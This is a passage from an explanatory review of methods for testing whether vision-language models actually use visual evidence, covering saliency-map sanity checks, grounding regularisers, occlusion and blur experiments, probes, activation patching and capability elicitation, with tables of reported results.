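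Fine-tuning eight models to lower the score raised their accuracy on the unusual pictures by an average of 4.5 points more than ordinary fine-tuning did. As with VQA-CP, a model can do better on such a test just by avoiding the usual answer, so the gain would also have to hold on ordinary pictures. Searching for extra instructions that lowered the score corrected 113 of the 374 answers Qwen3-VL-8B had got wrong. But the questions were true/false, so any change to a wrong answer made it right. The result doesn't show how many right answers the same search would have made wrong.

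### Why a plausible heat map is weak evidence

A program can highlight the dog in an image without any information about the model, but a heat map that does so is still persuasive because a person would also look at the dog. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, which only finds sharp changes in an image, and some of the heat maps looked strikingly similar to that output.

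They proposed two checks. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its answers should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

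Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The positive and negative values soon lost any relation to the original ones, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, so someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the change. One reason the outline remained is that the method multiplies the gradient by the input, so shapes in the picture appear in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

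Passing the checks shows only that a map depends on the model and its training. The map could still highlight the wrong region. Failing them is also less conclusive than it first seemed, because the result depends partly on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified check that used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

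Both papers tested networks that classify images. In visual question answering, another simple check is to ask two questions about the same picture. If the heat maps for "What colour is the bus?" and "Is the man smiling?" are the same, they probably show what stands out in the picture rather than what each answer depends on.

### Training models to use the regions people use

HINT and SCR, two methods from 2019, used gradients to train models as well as to examine them. Both start from UpDn, a model that divides an image into regions, and calculate how sensitive the probability of an answer is to each region. HINT penalises the model if its ranking of the regions differs from a ranking based on where people looked to answer the question. SCR uses people's written explanations to identify the important regions. It then penalises the model if the right answer is more sensitive to other regions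 than to these, or if a wrong answer is more sensitive than the right one to the most important region.

UpDn scores about 40% on VQA-CP v2, where the usual answers change between training and test. The published scores were 46.7% for HINT and 49.5% for SCR, which looked like good evidence that using the right image regions makes a model rely less on priors.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they reversed people's importance scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most important. In another they gave the regions random scores, and in a third they drew new random scores on every pass through the training data. The table shows average accuracy over five runs. The last two rows are for a simpler method of their own.

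| Training | VQA-CP v2, training | VQA-CP v2, test | VQA v2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, relevant regions | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random regions | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| HINT, changing random regions | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| SCR, relevant regions | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
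| SCR, fixed random regions | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| SCR, changing random regions | 69.6% | 49.2% | 61.5% |
| All answers penalised, on 1% of questions | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |
| All answers penalised, on every question | 75.7% | 48.2% | 62.4% |

The choice of regions changed test accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while the methods as a whole raised it by eight or nine points. Models trained on relevant regions also agreed with those trained on irrelevant or random ones about 90% of the time on which questions they got right, compared with about 85% for the original UpDn.

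Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. All the versions had lower training accuracy than UpDn. The researchers suggest that the extra penalties make a model less likely to give the usual answers, which helps on VQA-CP v2 but not on VQA v2, where every version did worse than UpDn.

To test this explanation, they designed a method that doesn't use image regions. It adds a penalty that pushes the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training questions was enough to reach 48.9%, close to SCR's result.

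Training on the regions that people found relevant made the models slightly better grounded by one measure, but no more accurate. The measure was how often a correct answer was most sensitive to a region outside the three that people found most relevant. This happened for 70% of correct answers with HINT and 80% with SCR, and more often in the versions trained on the wrong regions.

### A test that requires the right region

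Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, argue that accuracy did not improve because tests like VQA-CP don't require grounding. If a model can get the right answer from the wrong region, using the right region may not raise its score.

They checked this by sorting answers by whether they were correct and whether they depended on the objects relevant to the question. On a version of GQA re-split in the same way as VQA-CP, UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, 14.9% with good grounding and 29.7% with bad grounding. LXMERT answered 53.5% correctly, of which 36.2 points came with bad grounding. About two thirds of each model's correct answers were therefore badly grounded, even though the usual answers had changed.

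Reich and Schultz then built a test called GQA-AUG. They took questions whose answer is the name of an object, such as "cat", and replaced that object in the input with others of the same kind, such as a dog or a bird, without changing the question. The next table shows four models' results on the original and altered inputs, and their results on the altered inputs after training in which the relevant objects were always described accurately.

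| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, after accurate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 40.1% | 16.3% | 64.4% |
| LXMERT | 42.0% | 13.8% | 58.7% |
| MMN | 43.1% | 21.1% | 59.9% |
| MAC | 40.4% | 15.8% | 63.9% |

Before the new training, 20–38% of the correct answers on altered inputs were badly grounded. Afterwards, only 4–7% were. Accuracy on this test also improved.

The models in this experiment received lists of object names, attributes and positions, converted into numbers, instead of pixels. The test therefore shows whether a model uses the right item on the list, and reveals little about perception. It also doesn't change the finding that the gains of HINT and SCR on VQA-CP didn't depend on the right regions. But it suggests that their failure is weak evidence against grounding in general. Like matched pairs of images, the test works because it changes the relevant part of the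 input and the correct answer together.

### Removing the object from the picture

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, applied occlusion to current VLMs, mainly using POPE, the set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. They first deleted a random 75% of the image tokens just before they reached the language model. Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about three points of accuracy, or roughly nine of the 300 questions. Two larger models, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B, did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with all of them present.

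Lan and colleagues note that the image encoder may already have mixed information between patches, so deleting a token may not remove what it represented. To avoid this problem, they also changed the pixels before the image reached the encoder.

Seven models scored 94–98% on the full photographs, 76–81% when Lan and colleagues blacked out all but the bottom right quarter of each one, and 50–57% when the image was completely black. Lan and colleagues conclude that accuracy is insensitive to severe damage to the image.

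Overall accuracy exaggerates this, because about half of the questions are about objects that aren't in the photograph, and "no" stays correct for those when part of the photograph is covered. The supplement to *Seeing without Looking* gives separate results for absent and present objects, from a version of the test in which models could also answer "unknown". With only a quarter of the photograph visible, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 99% to 96% on absent objects, but from 95% to 58% on objects in the original photograph.

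The more precise tests removed only the object in the question. The researchers used other AI models to find the object and trace its outline, then made three altered versions of each photograph. They blacked out the object's pixels in the first and the whole rectangle around it in the second. In the third, an image editor replaced the object with an unrelated one. After checking the edits by hand, they had 117 usable photographs. The table shows how often each model still answered that the object was there.

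| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 94% | 67% | 46% | Not reported |

The effect depends on the benchmark. On MME, a broader test, blacking out the object reduced "yes" rates from 74–85% to 48–65%, and blacking out the rectangle reduced them to 20–45%.

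A model can become less confident without changing its answer, so Lan and colleagues also measured the margin, which is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". On questions whose original answer was "yes", the average margin was 4.56 with the full photograph, or odds of about 96 to 1. It fell to 2.20 (9 to 1) when they blacked out the object, 1.14 (3 to 1) for the rectangle and 1.05 for the replacement. With a completely black image it was −0.14, close to even odds. Blacking out the object lowered the margin in 86% of cases, so the models were responding to the object's pixels even when they still answered "yes".

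Allowing "unknown" as an answer made little difference for most models. With three quarters of the photograph black, none of them chose it more than 9% of the time. But when the photograph was mostly noise, Gemma-3-12B chose it 78% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time.

In another test, the researchers asked the model for a list of likely objects and ranked every possible first token by probability. The object in the original question had a median rank of 85, which they interpret as a sign that the model never relied on it strongly. But this ranking covers only the start of the list, and a model can detect a glove perfectly well and still mention the player first. The change after the edit is more informative, since replacing the object lowered the average probability of its name by 79%.

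### Why models still say "yes"

There are at least four reasons why a model might report an object that researchers have removed. Other parts of the input may still carry the same information. The model may infer the object from the scene. The outline of the black shape left in the object's place may reveal what it was. Or the model may have a prior that favours "yes" for that question, whatever the picture.

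Redundancy is a good explanation for the results with deleted tokens, because neighbouring tokens overlap and the encoder mixes them. It is less convincing when the object's pixels never reached the encoder, although a shadow or reflection could remain in the image.

Inferring the object from the scene can be reasonable. One of the paper's examples is a question about a baseball glove. If a black patch covers a fielder's hand, there is probably a glove behind it, so "yes" is a sensible answer even though the glove isn't visible. The test checks only whether the model changed its answer, so it counts this "yes" as a failure even though the scene gives good evidence for it.

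The outline could have a large effect too, because a black patch shaped like a giraffe still looks like a giraffe. Blacking out the whole rectangle lowered the "yes" rates by a further 10 to 31 points. But the rectangle hides the surroundings as well as the outline, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from each.

A prior based on the question alone seems unlikely to explain most of the answers. In the version with the "unknown" option, five of the seven models never answered "yes" when the whole image was black, and a sixth did so only once. This evidence isn't conclusive, because "no" is also the correct answer for a black rectangle.

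The replaced objects are the best evidence of a real failure. Nothing is hidden in these pictures, so the correct answer is "no", yet the models answered "yes" 27–63% of the time, compared with only 1–12% for questions about absent objects in unedited photographs. A scene that originally contained the object may suggest it more strongly than those photographs did. The editor may also have left traces of the original object or chosen a replacement that resembled it.

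Two further conditions would separate the four explanations, because each explanation predicts a different pair of answers. In the first, researchers would replace the object, its shadow and any reflection with ordinary background, which removes the outline but leaves the rest of the scene intact. In the second, they would paste the object's black outline into an unrelated scene that never contained the object.

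| Explanation | Object replaced with background | Outline in an unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant information | No | No |
| Inference from the scene | Yes | No |
| The outline | No | Yes |
| A prior from the question | Yes | Yes |

Real models would probably give a mixture of answers, so the useful result is how often each one occurs. Researchers would also need to edit an irrelevant patch of the same size in the original photographs to find out how much editing alone affects the answers.

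## Visual evidence a model encodes but does not use

When a model gives the usual answer to an unusual picture, it may have failed to encode the relevant detail, or it may have encoded the detail but answered from prior knowledge anyway. Covering parts of the image can't distinguish these failures, because it shows only which parts affect the answer. Researchers therefore examine the model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

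### Probes and their controls

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one piece of information from a model's internal states. To test whether a model encodes how many legs an animal has, researchers run the model on many pictures, save its internal states at one layer, and train the probe to predict the leg count from them, leaving the model unchanged. If the probe is accurate on new pictures, that layer contained the information in a form the probe could extract.

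But the probe may have learned to do the task itself. A photograph's pixels contain everything needed to count legs, so a powerful enough classifier could count them from the pixels alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, a language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, with as many possible labels as there were parts of speech, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. A probe can do this only by memorising which label goes with which word. Their measure, selectivity, is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

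| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (weighted sums only) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the large network could memorise almost anything, so its success is the weakest evidence about what ELMo encodes.

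Selectivity is only a rough guide. ELMo's states identify the word, and the word determines the random label, so in a sense the states encode the labels too. For this reason, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether only the probe can learn a control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the task trivial and unlike natural language, and that a pure memoriser solves it best.

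Studies of images often use simpler controls. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure what it could score by chance. Another control is to apply the same probe to the raw input. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), a study of how models judge the slant of textured surfaces, probes found almost no information about the surface's geometry in the image patches before the encoder processed them. The probes' success at later layers must therefore depend mostly on the encoder's processing.

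A probe can also detect something that only correlates with the answer. If every bird in a test has two legs and every dog has four, a probe can predict the number of legs from the species. It would be very accurate on that test but would predict four legs for a five-legged dog. Testing the probe on matched pairs of normal and altered animals would reveal this error.

Even a probe that recovers the answer shows only that the information is available. To test whether the model uses it, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two matched pictures, copy the internal state at one layer from the first run into the second, and let the remaining layers continue as normal. If the second run's answer moves towards the first's, the copied state affected it.

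### Comparing a model with its own encoder

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared VLMs with the image encoders inside them. Several of their tasks show a marked point in one picture and four candidate points in another, and ask which candidate matches. To test the encoder alone, they compared its features at the marked points and took the most similar candidate as its answer. They gave the VLM the same pictures with a written multiple-choice question. The table gives results for the encoder DINOv2 and a VLM built on it.

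| Task | Chance | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views of a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Same part of two similar objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Parts with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Which object is closer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Which picture has the same art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
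| Which picture shows a different object | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

Only the depth task required a trained probe, so in the other tasks no probe could have learned the answer. But the researchers fed the encoder's features straight into a comparison designed for the task, while the VLM had to understand the question, find the labelled dots and reply with a letter. Some of the VLM's scores are below chance, which suggests that it had trouble with the format or preferred certain letters. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) points out that a gap isn't evidence of a deeper failure if correcting the model's bias towards certain answers closes it. Such a correction greatly improved GPT-4o's results on NaturalBench.

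To check whether a better prompt would help, Fu and colleagues trained up to ten extra input vectors on 1,000 examples of each task, but the gains were small. They also applied their readouts to the image tokens at each layer of the language model and found that the visual information mostly survived. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the language model also refines some of the visual information it receives. Fu and colleagues found that fine-tuning the language model improved accuracy on most tasks more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector did, so they conclude that the main weakness is in how the language model uses visual information.

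The VLMs in the table are an extreme case. Their developers trained only the projector, so the language model never learned to work with images. But three widely used models of the time, InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, also did worse than their own encoders.

One reason may be that these models handle images largely through words. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models did much better on things that have names than on things that don't, although probes found enough information for both in the models' internal states. Teaching the models made-up names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap.

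### Measuring the reaction to a blur

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured how much a model's output changes after a blur to the part of the image the question asks about. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) compares the probabilities of each possible next token, p with the clear image and q with the blurred one:

VSI = Σ p × ln(p / q)

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the blur changes nothing. Here are some invented examples for a yes/no question.

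| "Yes", clear image | "Yes", blurred image | VSI |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 0.025 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.037 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.020 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.226 |

Zhang counts a question as insensitive if its VSI is below 0.05. Across six open models and three benchmarks, 40–97% of questions were insensitive by this definition. The first three rows of the table would also count as insensitive, although the odds of "yes" fell from 99:1 to 19:1 in the first row and the answer changed in the third.

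In a check on 200 questions, blurring the relevant region left Qwen3-VL-8B's output stable on 41.5% of them, while blurring the whole image did so on only 6%. The model was therefore using the image on nearly all of these questions, and when only the relevant region was blurred, the rest of the image was often enough to keep its output stable.

The method for finding the relevant region probably inflates the count as well. A program picks out the main noun in the question, and an object detector looks for it in the image. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, yet the detector found a region for more than 97% of Zhang's POPE questions, so it must often have marked something else. If the question is about an absent spoon and Zhang blurs a fork instead, the model should still answer "no".

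The same questions tended to have low scores in different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang suggests this is because the models' image encoders had similar pretraining. A simpler explanation is that on some questions the blur removed little that mattered for any model.

Zhang tested whether the encoders registered the blur by training linear probes to tell blurred images from clear ones. The test used 83 images on which Qwen3-VL-8B had been insensitive to the blur. The probes were right 72–79% of the time, depending on the model, while the models' top answer changed for only 2–11% of the images. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 66–71 percentage points between what the encoder represents and what affects the answer.

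That gap overstates how much visual evidence the model encodes but does not use, because a probe performing at chance would still be right half the time. Even if the encoder's output contained no information about the blur, subtracting 2–11% from 50% would give a gap of 39–48 points.

A more serious problem is that a probe can detect a blur from how sharp the edges are, without any information about what was blurred. If a bus is still recognisable through the blur, a good model should register the blur and still answer "yes" when asked whether there is a bus. Zhang's probes show that the encoders respond to the change, but to show that a model ignored the evidence for an answer, researchers need a probe that reads that answer.

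The index also does not reliably predict mistakes. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of questions wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. But on MMVP, a test of basic visual distinctions, it got 15% of the least sensitive fifth wrong and 25% of the most sensitive fifth.

### Reading the answer inside the model

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, trained probes to read the answer itself, a number from 1 to 9. They used ordinary photographs for which each model had given the correct count, 19,753 of them for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A separate probe at each layer read the state at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers. They then applied these probes to images from VLMBias, the test of familiar subjects with one detail changed. Because the probes were trained on other photographs, they couldn't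 have memorised the altered images.

In 49.8% of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the usual number, a probe at some intermediate layer had assigned more than half its probability to the true number. For the 7B version, the figure was 62.5%. In these cases, the usual number became dominant in later layers. Zhou and colleagues counted only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on new ordinary photographs.

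This is much better evidence than detecting a blur, but the percentages may be too high. A case counted if a probe found the true number at just one layer, and a model with about 30 layers gives many chances for a false match. The true number is also often only one away from the usual one, so a small error could produce it. Checking how often the probes give one leg too many at any layer for an unaltered animal would help show how common false matches are. In the remaining cases, about half for the smaller model, no probe clearly found the true number, so the model may have missed the change.

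To link the internal states to the output, Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of normal and altered images. The 3B model counted correctly on 138 of the normal images, and for 131 of those it gave the same answer to the altered version. For each pair, the researchers measured how far the alteration moved the probe's reading towards the new number and how far it moved the model's output.

The two measurements were only weakly related in the middle third of the 3B model's layers (a slope of 0.12) but strongly related in the last third (0.88). A strong relationship at the end is almost inevitable, because the model computes its output directly from the last layer. It is more interesting that the strong relationship began so late, 71% of the way through the network in the 3B model, 59% in the 7B model and 77% in LLaVA-7B.

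### What a swap of states shows

Zhou and colleagues then swapped states in the 3B model. They ran it on the normal image, replaced the state at the last prompt position with the one from the altered image, and measured the change in the log-odds of the altered number over the usual one. Swaps in the first half of the network had little effect. The change was 0.067 for a swap just before layer 27, 0.223 for one just after it, and 0.301 for one at the end of the network. Almost all of the increase across layer 27 came from its attention step, which moves information between positions.

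An early swap can fail even if the model uses the information. The image tokens in the receiving run still come from the normal picture, and later layers can read them again and override the swapped state. The experiment therefore shows when the evidence reaches the position where the model answers, but it doesn't show that earlier layers ignored it.

A swap at the last layer reproduces the full effect of the altered image on the output, so the final value, 0.301, is the whole effect. It multiplies the odds of the altered number by only about 1.35. The extra leg did influence the model's output, but on average far too little to overcome a strong preference for the usual number.

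Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3B model on pairs from VLMBias, which raised its accuracy on the images they analysed from 11.6% to 65.2%. The fine-tuning changed only the language model, which suggests that the encoder already supplied much of the information needed. But the training data included 30 slightly varied copies of each image from the same test, so the model may have memorised some of the answers. Transplanting only the middle layers of the tuned model into the original raised accuracy to 24.3%. Transplanting more and more layers, starting from the end of the network, eventually produced the full gain.

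### Answers that survive a blur

In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed three models the images from 12 benchmarks at seven increasing levels of blur, the strongest of which left no outlines recognisable. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it was the same at every level. A model that guessed afresh each time would meet this standard on a yes/no question only once in 128 times. On average, 32.2% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers, 28.7% of the 7B version's and 48.1% of LLaVA-7B's were unchanged.

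These figures need not conflict with Zhang's finding that only 6% of questions were insensitive to a blur of the whole image, because the two studies measure different things. A blur can change a model's probabilities a lot without changing its top answer.

On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, the strongest blur lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 56.8%, while the answers that never changed were still 93.3% correct. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmarks reward answers that don't respond to the lost detail, but an answer that never changes is as correct on the blurred image as on the clear one. The 93.3% is therefore the accuracy those answers had before any blur, close to the 92.7% for all answers.

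Many of these answers may have been sensible. As with the blacked-out photographs, a model that answers "no" when it can't detect an object will keep its original "no" answers, most of which were right. About half of the answers on RePOPE stayed the same, which fits this explanation.

The blur removed nearly all the useful evidence. Across all the benchmarks, accuracy at the strongest blur was 34–37%, about the same as the 34–38% the models scored without any image.

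### How models weigh the image against the prior

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested whether models, like people, rely more on their priors when a picture is unclear. They used pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot, and included a picture only if the model gave the expected answer without seeing it. Eleven open models followed the image in 64–82% of these conflicts, so they relied far less on their priors than the models tested on VLMBias did.

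The researchers blurred the pictures or added noise, then fitted this equation for each model:

log-odds of following the image = a × ln(clarity) − b × (strength of the prior) + c

For a blur of width σ, clarity is 1/(1 + σ²). The strength of the prior is how strongly the model prefers the expected answer when it has no image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a was 0.31 and b was 0.22. If that model follows the image 75% of the time on clear images, a blur of width 10 would lower this to about 42%. Strengthening the prior by two units instead would lower it from 75% to about 66%.

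Both effects were clear in ten of the eleven models, and they added together. In the models tested at a fixed input size, the strongest blur reduced how often they followed the image by 20 to 48 points, whether the prior was weak or strong. But clarity and prior strength together explained only 3–10% of the variation in models' decisions, so this equation predicts poorly what a model will do with any particular picture.

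The evidence in the image came mainly from the object that contradicted the prior. When the whole image was blurry, restoring only that object made models follow the image 10 to 35 points more often. Sharpening the object in a clear image didn't help, and cropping the image to the object usually made things worse.

Vankadaru and DuTell then traced the evidence through the network by copying states from a run on a grey version of each picture into the run on the original. In early layers, the copied states affected the answer only if they replaced those of the image tokens. In late layers, they mattered mainly at the position where the model answers. In all eleven models, the evidence moved from the image tokens to the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. It has to move at some point, since the model takes in the image at one end and produces the answer at the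 other, but the depth of the move fits the late influence that Zhou and colleagues found.

Each attention step is divided among many heads. For each model, the researchers used half of the pictures to find the 20 heads that contributed most to the answer the image supported, then disabled those heads on the other half. In seven of the eight model types, this reversed 4–25% of the decisions that had followed the image, while disabling randomly chosen heads reversed at most 6.5%. These heads carry some of the evidence, but most decisions stayed the same without them, so the evidence must also reach the answer in other ways.

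Amplifying the same heads threefold reversed 12–33% of the decisions that had followed the prior. On a second set of pictures, it reversed more decisions than amplifying random heads in only five of nine models. The models also used much the same internal pathway when the image agreed with the prior, so following the prior doesn't seem to involve a special mechanism that researchers could switch off.

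*Seeing but Not Believing* reports a similar pattern in attention weights. Deeper layers often attend to the right part of the image even when the model's answer is wrong. The experiments with swapped states and disabled heads are stronger evidence, because attention alone doesn't show that the model used that part of the image.

### Probing for answers that ignore the image

*Mirage Probes* tests whether a model's internal states reveal that it answered without relying on the image. The researchers labelled a reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and not mirage-like if it expressed uncertainty or declined to answer when the image was missing. To keep a question's topic from predicting the label, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and looked for two wordings of the same question whose replies had different labels.

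The table compares linear probes with a simple classifier that used only the words in the replies. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Benchmark | Ovis2.5-2B, probe | Ovis2.5-2B, words | Qwen3-VL-32B, probe | Qwen3-VL-32B, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probes always did better, by between 1 and 13 points. The paper concludes that they detect something deeper than wording. This is plausible for VQA-RAD, but where the advantage is small, a better text classifier might match the probes. Other probes, given the difference between the model's states with and without the image, scored up to 98%. The labels also come from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, which makes the high score less surprising.

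Because the labels are only a proxy for ignoring the image, the probes may also partly detect which questions have predictable answers.

The paper also proposes that mirages have two causes, with the model either answering from text alone or forming a false internal image and answering from that. Its main evidence is that the probes work best on VQA-RAD, where the question text gives little help with the answer. If mixing the two causes lowered accuracy on the other two benchmarks, probes trained only on the questions there that seemed to need an image should have been more accurate, but they weren't. The researchers call the idea a hypothesis and their evidence correlational.

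### Larger and closed models

Together, the studies make a good case that open VLMs sometimes encode visual evidence but give it too little weight. It is much less certain how many mistakes this explains. Probes found the true number in only about half to two thirds of the failures that Zhou and colleagues examined, and amplifying the relevant heads corrected at most a third of the failures in *Believing Is Seeing*. Some of the other failures could be failures of perception, although *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* points out that a weak probe result doesn't prove the information is absent.

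Outside researchers can't run these tests on the largest commercial models because they don't have access to the models' internal states. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) probed two small open models and found that their encoders captured enough detail for simple tasks, such as judging whether two circles overlap, that the models themselves often failed. The paper argues that the results should extend to the commercial models, since larger models probably encode this information if small ones do. But that argument applies only to encoding, and a stronger language model, or one that trained on images from the start, may make much better use of the same information.

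Making a model larger may not be enough to make it use the visual evidence it encodes. In Zhang's study, Qwen2.5-VL-32B was insensitive to the blur about as often as the 7B version, though two models from one family are a small sample. Long written reasoning could make more of a difference. Zhou and colleagues read the model's internal state just before it gave a one-number answer, but a model that reasons first can describe the picture and count step by step, so evidence that has little effect at that point could still affect the final answer.

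The only direct evidence on recent commercial models in these studies is behavioural. Vankadaru and DuTell gave their conflicting pictures to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and all three followed the image more often when it was clearer. When the researchers cropped each picture to the object that contradicted the prior, the models answered according to the image 83–91% of the time, compared with 30–51% for a random crop of the same size. These models therefore depend on the same part of the picture as the open ones do. But when they follow the prior, their answers alone can't show whether they encoded the evidence against it.

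## Testing for capabilities a model does not normally show

A model that encodes visual evidence but still gives the usual answer might use that evidence if it were prompted differently or fine-tuned. A latent capability is one that a model has but does not normally show, and evaluators call attempts to bring it out elicitation. Safety evaluators want to know the most a model can do, because other people may later find better prompts or tools than they did.

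A model's usual score on a maths test can be far below its ability. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without training it. Astra edited 0.016% of the model's weights, and accuracy on the maths test MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains that 93% of the original model's answers had hit the length limit without reaching a result, because the model kept repeating itself. The edit stopped the repetition but added no mathematical ability.

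### Two ways to misjudge a capability

Evaluators can credit a model with perception when its answer came from a prior, or miss perception that a prior overrode. Suppose two models count the legs of dogs in photographs, some of which have been edited. The first model can't count legs and always outputs "four". The second encodes the right number but also outputs "four", because its prior is stronger. The evaluators then add a hint that some of the dogs have five legs.

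| Model | Five-legged dogs, no hint | Five-legged dogs, with hint | Four-legged dogs, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't count legs | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Encodes the number | 0% | 95% | 95% |

Without the hint, neither model seems able to count, although the second one can. With the hint, the first model's accuracy on five-legged dogs rises by 50 points, but only because it has started guessing. We can tell because its accuracy on four-legged dogs drops from 100% to 50%. A hint also raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the altered animals in VLMBias, but that test included no normal animals, so the gain could reflect either counting or guessing.

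### Hints in the prompt

Evaluators can measure how much an elicitation prompt reveals about the answer by doing a hint-only run, with the prompt but not the image. They need four scores in total, as in this invented example.

| Prompt | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 30% |
| Elicitation | 40% | 62% |

The elicitation prompt raised accuracy by 32 points with the image and by 30 points without it. The gains differ by only two points, so the prompt seems to have barely improved the model's use of the image.

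But the subtraction assumes that the hint is worth as many points with the image as without it. If the model already answers a question from the image, the hint can't improve that answer. Suppose instead that the model reads the answer from the image on a share k of the questions, and on the rest does as well as it would blind. If b is its blind accuracy, then:

k = (sighted accuracy − b) / (1 − b)

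This is the earlier correction for guessing, with blind accuracy in place of the chance level. The value of k is 20/90, or 22%, for the ordinary prompt and 22/60, or 37%, for the elicitation prompt. By this calculation, the elicitation prompt helped the model use the image on many more questions.

The four scores can't show which assumption is right. Matched pairs of images avoid this problem because a program that ignores the images can answer correctly for both images in at most a quarter of the pairs on average, no matter how much the prompt gives away. This works only if both images come with exactly the same hint. For example, including an instruction to look for a fifth leg with only the altered dog would break this rule.

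### Fine-tuning and weight edits

Fine-tuning can teach a model the answer patterns of a test. To control for this, evaluators fine-tune two copies of the model on the same examples, in the same order and for the same number of steps, one with the images and one without. They then test both copies on new questions, again giving images only to the first. A model fine-tuned without images can score very well. The text-only radiology model, for example, outscored frontier multimodal models on chest X-ray questions, although it had no counterpart fine-tuned with images.

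If a copy of the model trained and tested with images scores 80% and a copy trained and tested without them scores 70%, only the ten-point difference is evidence that the model uses images. The prompts also differ in format, since only the first copy's prompts include images. A third copy, trained and tested with images from other questions, controls for this difference.

Even a large gap between the copies doesn't show that the capability was latent, because fine-tuning on thousands of pictures may teach a model to perceive something new. One check is to repeat the procedure on a model that should have no latent capability to bring out. Takehi and colleagues did this with their weight edit. According to Maier (2026) in *Weight-Space Programming*, they tried to improve Gemma 3 270M in the same way, but this model rarely gets stuck in loops, and its score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

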